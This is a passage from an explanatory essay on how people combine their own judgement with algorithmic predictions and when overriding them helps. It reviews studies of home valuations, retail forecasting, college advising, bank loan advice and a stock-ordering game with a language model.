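Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show over-reliance. Prices of similar homes elsewhere can be useful evidence, and many sellers know little about the market. The effect was largest in Austin (0.88%), where sale prices don't have to be made public, and smaller in Boston (0.64%) and Pittsburgh (0.55%). Sellers should give a model more weight when they have less to go on. They also responded less to the Zestimate when Zillow's estimates for comparable homes nearby had been far from those homes' actual prices. But they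 relied on it more when it was close to or above the value indicated by local homes than when it was below, which looks more like wishful thinking.

Sellers may also follow a Zestimate they don't believe, because buyers will see it next to the asking price. Fu and colleagues found that among homes with the same listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing was associated with a 0.26% higher sale price and 3.9% fewer days to find a buyer. A seller who knows the kitchen is worth $30,000 might still hesitate to ask for all of it if the page shows a Zestimate of $400,000.

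Once a house is listed, Zillow quickly updates the Zestimate, and the new figure follows the listing price closely. The public estimate then includes some of the seller's private information, so a buyer's agent who adds $30,000 for the kitchen may be counting the kitchen's value twice. The seller's mistakes can get into the Zestimate too. Fu and colleagues worried that such errors would spread from house to house, but they found no sign of this after the pandemic shock of March 2020.

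### Automated values in 2026

Most figures on how people use automated valuations in 2026 come from the property industry. *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (Han, 2026) reports surveys in which 82% of consumers used AI insights and 53% said they would buy a home with no human involvement, but only 25% felt very comfortable completing the purchase alone. These survey answers may not match what people would do when buying a home.

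Agents increasingly meet clients who already have a price in mind. *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (McGuire, 2026) describes friction over listing prices when sellers have consulted ChatGPT or the Zestimate. Another trade article, *6 Musts to Share With Buyers About Why You Rule Over AI* (Larsen, 2026), advises agents to tell buyers that AI can't match an agent's "hyper-local expertise". Agents who say this are claiming to have private information. The claim may well be true of a particular house, but an agent who wants to keep the client has a reason to make it about every house.

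The number of appraisers is falling. Sexton (2026), in *How tech is helping appraisals keep pace with a shrinking workforce*, reports the views of an executive at the appraisal company Class Valuation as the US industry prepares for UAD 3.6, a new standard for appraisal data. If having fewer appraisers leads to fewer visits, there will be fewer chances to notice problems such as damp. But what appraisers record in a standard format could later become an input to a model. Whiddon (2026), in the opinion piece *AI is Changing Home Value Estimates Beyond Zestimate*, argues that consumers' use of AI is already pushing the industry towards more transparent models with more complete data.

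### Overrides in forecasting and retail

Businesses often let staff adjust software forecasts, and they keep records of the results. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and compared both the software's forecasts and the adjusted ones with actual demand. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, summarise the most influential finding, which is that small adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate while larger ones tended to improve them.

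We would expect this if people make large adjustments when they know something specific, such as that a supermarket is planning a promotion, and small ones when they just feel that a number looks a bit low. This pattern can be consistent with the study of drug sales forecasts, where the experts who departed modestly from the model deserved the most weight. An expert who leaves most forecasts alone and makes a few large changes also departs modestly on average.

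Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and more often went in the wrong direction. The forecasters seem to have been too optimistic, which private information would not explain.

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied price managers at the fashion retailer Zara during seven clearance sales. Software recommended markdown prices, managers decided whether to use them, and the researchers measured how often and by how much managers deviated. Managers followed the software more closely when it predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale. The researchers attribute this to managers paying more attention to stock and sales, which they could easily see, than to revenue, which the software was designed to maximise. Two changes that drew attention to revenue made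 managers follow the recommendations more often and increased revenue.

Some of these managers may have had good private information about their customers. But a manager who wants to clear stock will choose different prices from software built to maximize revenue, even if the manager accepts the software's demand forecast.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool's decisions about phasing out products. Overrides reduced profitability by about 6% on average, but increased it for products in their growth stage. A likely reason is that a model has little sales history for a growing product, while a merchant may know why it is selling. For a mature product, the model already has most of the relevant information from years of sales. The merchants would have done best to override the tool only for growing products.

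### Why adjustments at work are hard to interpret

Company records rarely include the forecaster's own estimate from before they saw the software's. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 units and a forecaster changes this to 130. The forecaster may have expected 160 and moved halfway to the software's figure, or may have accepted the 100 and added 30 for a promotion missing from the software's data. The records would be identical in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from them whether the forecaster was averaging or correcting for private information.

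People also choose which predictions to override, so their forecasts should be compared with the software's forecasts for the same products. Suppose a forecaster changes 200 of 1,000 forecasts, and the final forecasts miss by 25% on those 200 products and by 10% on the other 800. If the software alone would have missed by 35% on the 200, the changes reduced the error by 10 percentage points, even though it is still higher than on the other 800. This comparison doesn't show whether the forecaster should adjust more often, because the 200 were probably the products they knew most about.

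A retailer can compare two forecasts with the same sales figure, but it can't compare two prices this way, because it charges only one and never finds out how much it would have sold at the other. That makes an experiment like the one at the car-parts retailer useful.

The final figure may not be the person's honest estimate. A manager who gets blamed for empty shelves but not for leftover stock has a reason to raise every forecast. A valuer who hopes for more work from a lender may be reluctant to value a house below the amount the loan requires. Both adjustments look like under-reliance on the model, but they would continue even if the person trusted it completely.

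### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, argues that people may override an algorithm to protect their reputation. The argument uses a yes-or-no forecast, such as whether an investment will pay off, and goes as follows:

1. Some workers are more accurate than the algorithm and others are less accurate. Workers know which kind they are, but their employer doesn't.
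2. The employer sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome.
3. Workers want their employer to think they are skilled.
4. Suppose everyone uses the algorithm in the best way, so that less skilled workers always copy it and skilled workers always report their own view. Then only skilled workers ever override it.
5. The employer would therefore take any override as proof of skill, even if it turned out to be wrong.
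6. A less skilled worker could then look skilled just by disagreeing with the algorithm, and would have every reason to do so.

The best use of the algorithm therefore can't last. In the outcome Weitzner derives, skilled workers always report their own view. Less skilled workers sometimes do the same when they disagree with the algorithm, even though they know it is more likely to be right. A wrong override now counts against them, which keeps them from doing this every time.

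The loss can be large. Suppose the algorithm is right 70% of the time, skilled workers 80% and less skilled workers 60%, with equal numbers of skilled and less skilled workers and unrelated errors. If everyone used the algorithm in the best way, forecasts would be right 75% of the time. In Weitzner's model, however, the less skilled workers override the algorithm in about 89% of the cases where they disagree with it, and overall accuracy falls to about 70.6%, barely better than the algorithm alone.

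Weitzner cites some evidence that fits. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, though Weitzner says some of this could be simple error. Another study found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, so people may be right to worry about how following an algorithm looks to others.

The model covers a single forecast, but an employer who can look back over hundreds of overrides would find it much easier to tell skill from bluff. The model also treats skill as fixed, although the same valuer may know more than the algorithm about a house with a new kitchen and less about the one next door. Some people have the opposite motive. A valuer who might have to defend a figure in court may prefer to stay close to the algorithm's prediction, because a mistake is easier to explain if the algorithm also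 made it.

A company could fairly easily test whether managers override an algorithm to improve their reputation. An override can only impress bosses who know what the algorithm recommended, so the company could hide the recommendations from some managers' bosses and see whether those managers overrode fewer of them.

### Looking for private information in records

Records can show whether people have information that the model lacks, even without an experiment. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. It pairs cases that the model can't tell apart and checks whether people's judgements still predict which case will have the higher outcome.

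Here are six invented pairs of houses. The two houses in each pair have the same recorded facts, so the model predicts the same price for both.

| Pair | Model's prediction | Agent's estimates | Sale prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $400,000 | $430,000 and $395,000 | $440,000 and $380,000 |
| B | $350,000 | $360,000 and $340,000 | $365,000 and $345,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $530,000 and $490,000 | $510,000 and $480,000 |
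| D | $300,000 | $310,000 and $300,000 | $295,000 and $305,000 |
| E | $450,000 | $470,000 and $440,000 | $480,000 and $430,000 |
| F | $600,000 | $620,000 and $570,000 | $640,000 and $590,000 |

If the agent knew only the recorded facts, any difference between the two estimates in a pair would be random, and swapping them would be as likely to improve the estimates as to make them worse. In five of the six pairs, all except D, swapping makes them worse, because the agent gave the higher estimate to the house that sold for more.

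There are 64 ways to swap or not swap the six pairs. Only one of them, swapping D and leaving the rest, has a smaller total squared error than the agent's actual estimates. So an agent with no private information would do at least this well only 2 times in 64, or about 3% of the time. This is reasonably good evidence that the agent noticed something about these houses that the model had no data on. With thousands of pairs, researchers try a random sample of swaps instead of all of them.

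The test separates private information from skill at using public information. An agent who is better than the model at judging what floor area is worth does no better on the test, because the two houses in a pair have the same floor area. The test also doesn't measure accuracy, so the result would be the same if the agent had overvalued every house by $70,000. People can therefore pass the test and still be less accurate than the model, in which case the company should use what they know but not their unadjusted estimates.

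Real records rarely contain perfect pairs. If one house in a pair is slightly larger, the agent may pass the test by noticing the size. The test also assumes that an estimate doesn't affect the outcome, which is false if the agent's estimate becomes the listing price and that price affects what buyers offer.

### College advisers at Georgia State University

That last problem is much bigger when people take actions instead of making predictions. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. The advisers were part of a randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers met them regularly. After four years, students in the programme averaged grades 0.16 points higher than those with ordinary advising, and after six years,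 more of them had graduated.

The trial shows that the programme as a whole worked at Georgia State, but not whether the advisers' own judgement contributed. None of the other ten institutions that tried the programme had significant positive effects. To test the advisers' contribution, Schechtman and colleagues used logs of 3,507 meetings with 424 students, in which advisers had recorded what they did from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers paired students who had similar records when they enrolled, then tested whether each action predicted who would get high grades or return the next term.

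Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of advisers' actions were potentially based on information that an algorithm lacked. They counted every instance of the five types of action that passed the test, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions in the records. The estimate probably overstates how often advisers used such information, because a type of action could pass the test even if advisers had used private information in only some instances.

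Helping students plan their degrees predicted high grades, and recommending a schedule predicted that they would return. The other three actions, including correcting a student's schedule, predicted lower grades. Advisers may have been picking out students who were in trouble for reasons the data didn't show, or the advice may have done harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can't show which explanation is right, because different causes can produce exactly the same data.

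They therefore also read the advisers' notes, which mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. One adviser found classes in buildings close together for a student whose medical condition made it hard to walk far. An algorithm with only enrolment data would not have accounted for that condition.

But the pairs were matched on what the university knew when the students enrolled. By the students' third year, an adviser could see two years of grades, which an algorithm could also use if given them. An adviser who acted on last term's bad grades could therefore pass this test without any private information. Students who intend to return are also more likely to ask for help with a schedule, so giving that help would predict their return even if the adviser used no special judgment.

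### Bank advisers with the final say

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank to test what happens when professionals can override an AI. They asked 27 experienced bankers to judge personal loans as investments for customers. Each banker saw ten loans, rated the risk of default and said whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could change both answers. The bankers earned money for correct recommendations.

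The bankers used the AI's ratings but didn't copy them. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. The bankers were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had too few bankers and loans to rule out a small loss or gain in accuracy.

The bankers had no reason to do better, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used. The result is still somewhat reassuring, since professionals with the final say and no extra information could have done much worse.

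The researchers then gave the advice to the bank's customers, who were deciding how to invest. Customers followed it more closely when they heard that a banker and an AI had produced it together than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. Yet each set of advice was correct on seven of the ten loans that customers saw. A further online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable trusting a person, even though they didn't think the banker made the advice better.

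These customers benefited because the advice was worth following. But a valuer's signature might similarly make a lender more confident in a model's price, even if the valuer had added nothing to it.

### People and language models managing stock

In the study by Baek and colleagues, people with the final say improved the results. In a classroom game, 69 participants decided how much stock of a product to order in each period. A standard formula recommended an order based on past demand. In some versions, a language model also made a recommendation and explained it in writing. The table shows average profits on a scale that makes different products comparable.

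| Who decided | Profit score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional written guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who could see the language model's advice and then decide for themselves did best, with profits about 11% higher than the model's alone. People who could only send the model written guidance every four periods did no better than the model alone.

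The average score could be good without anyone gaining from combining their judgement with the AI's, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore asked how many players beat both the AI and what they would have scored without it. Nobody played the same product with and without the AI, so they could only work out a minimum. Suppose the better of the AI's score and a player's own unaided score is 0.5 or less for 70% of players, but only 10% of players with the AI's advice score 0.5 or less. Then at least 60% must have done better with the advice than either they or the AI could have done alone. The actual minimum was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product. A few of these players may have been lucky. For one product the average gain was slightly negative, so other players must have lost by overriding good advice.

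Players mostly departed from the language model's advice when they had an identifiable reason. They ordered fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached, and they reacted to sudden jumps in demand. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and players corrected for it by ordering more.

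The language model had the same dates and delivery records as the players, so none of this was strictly private information. The players noticed things in the data that the model missed. This advantage may not last as long as that of having seen the kitchen. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models could narrow or even reverse the gap between letting people decide and letting them only give guidance. A model that reliably detected missing deliveries would leave the players with less to correct.
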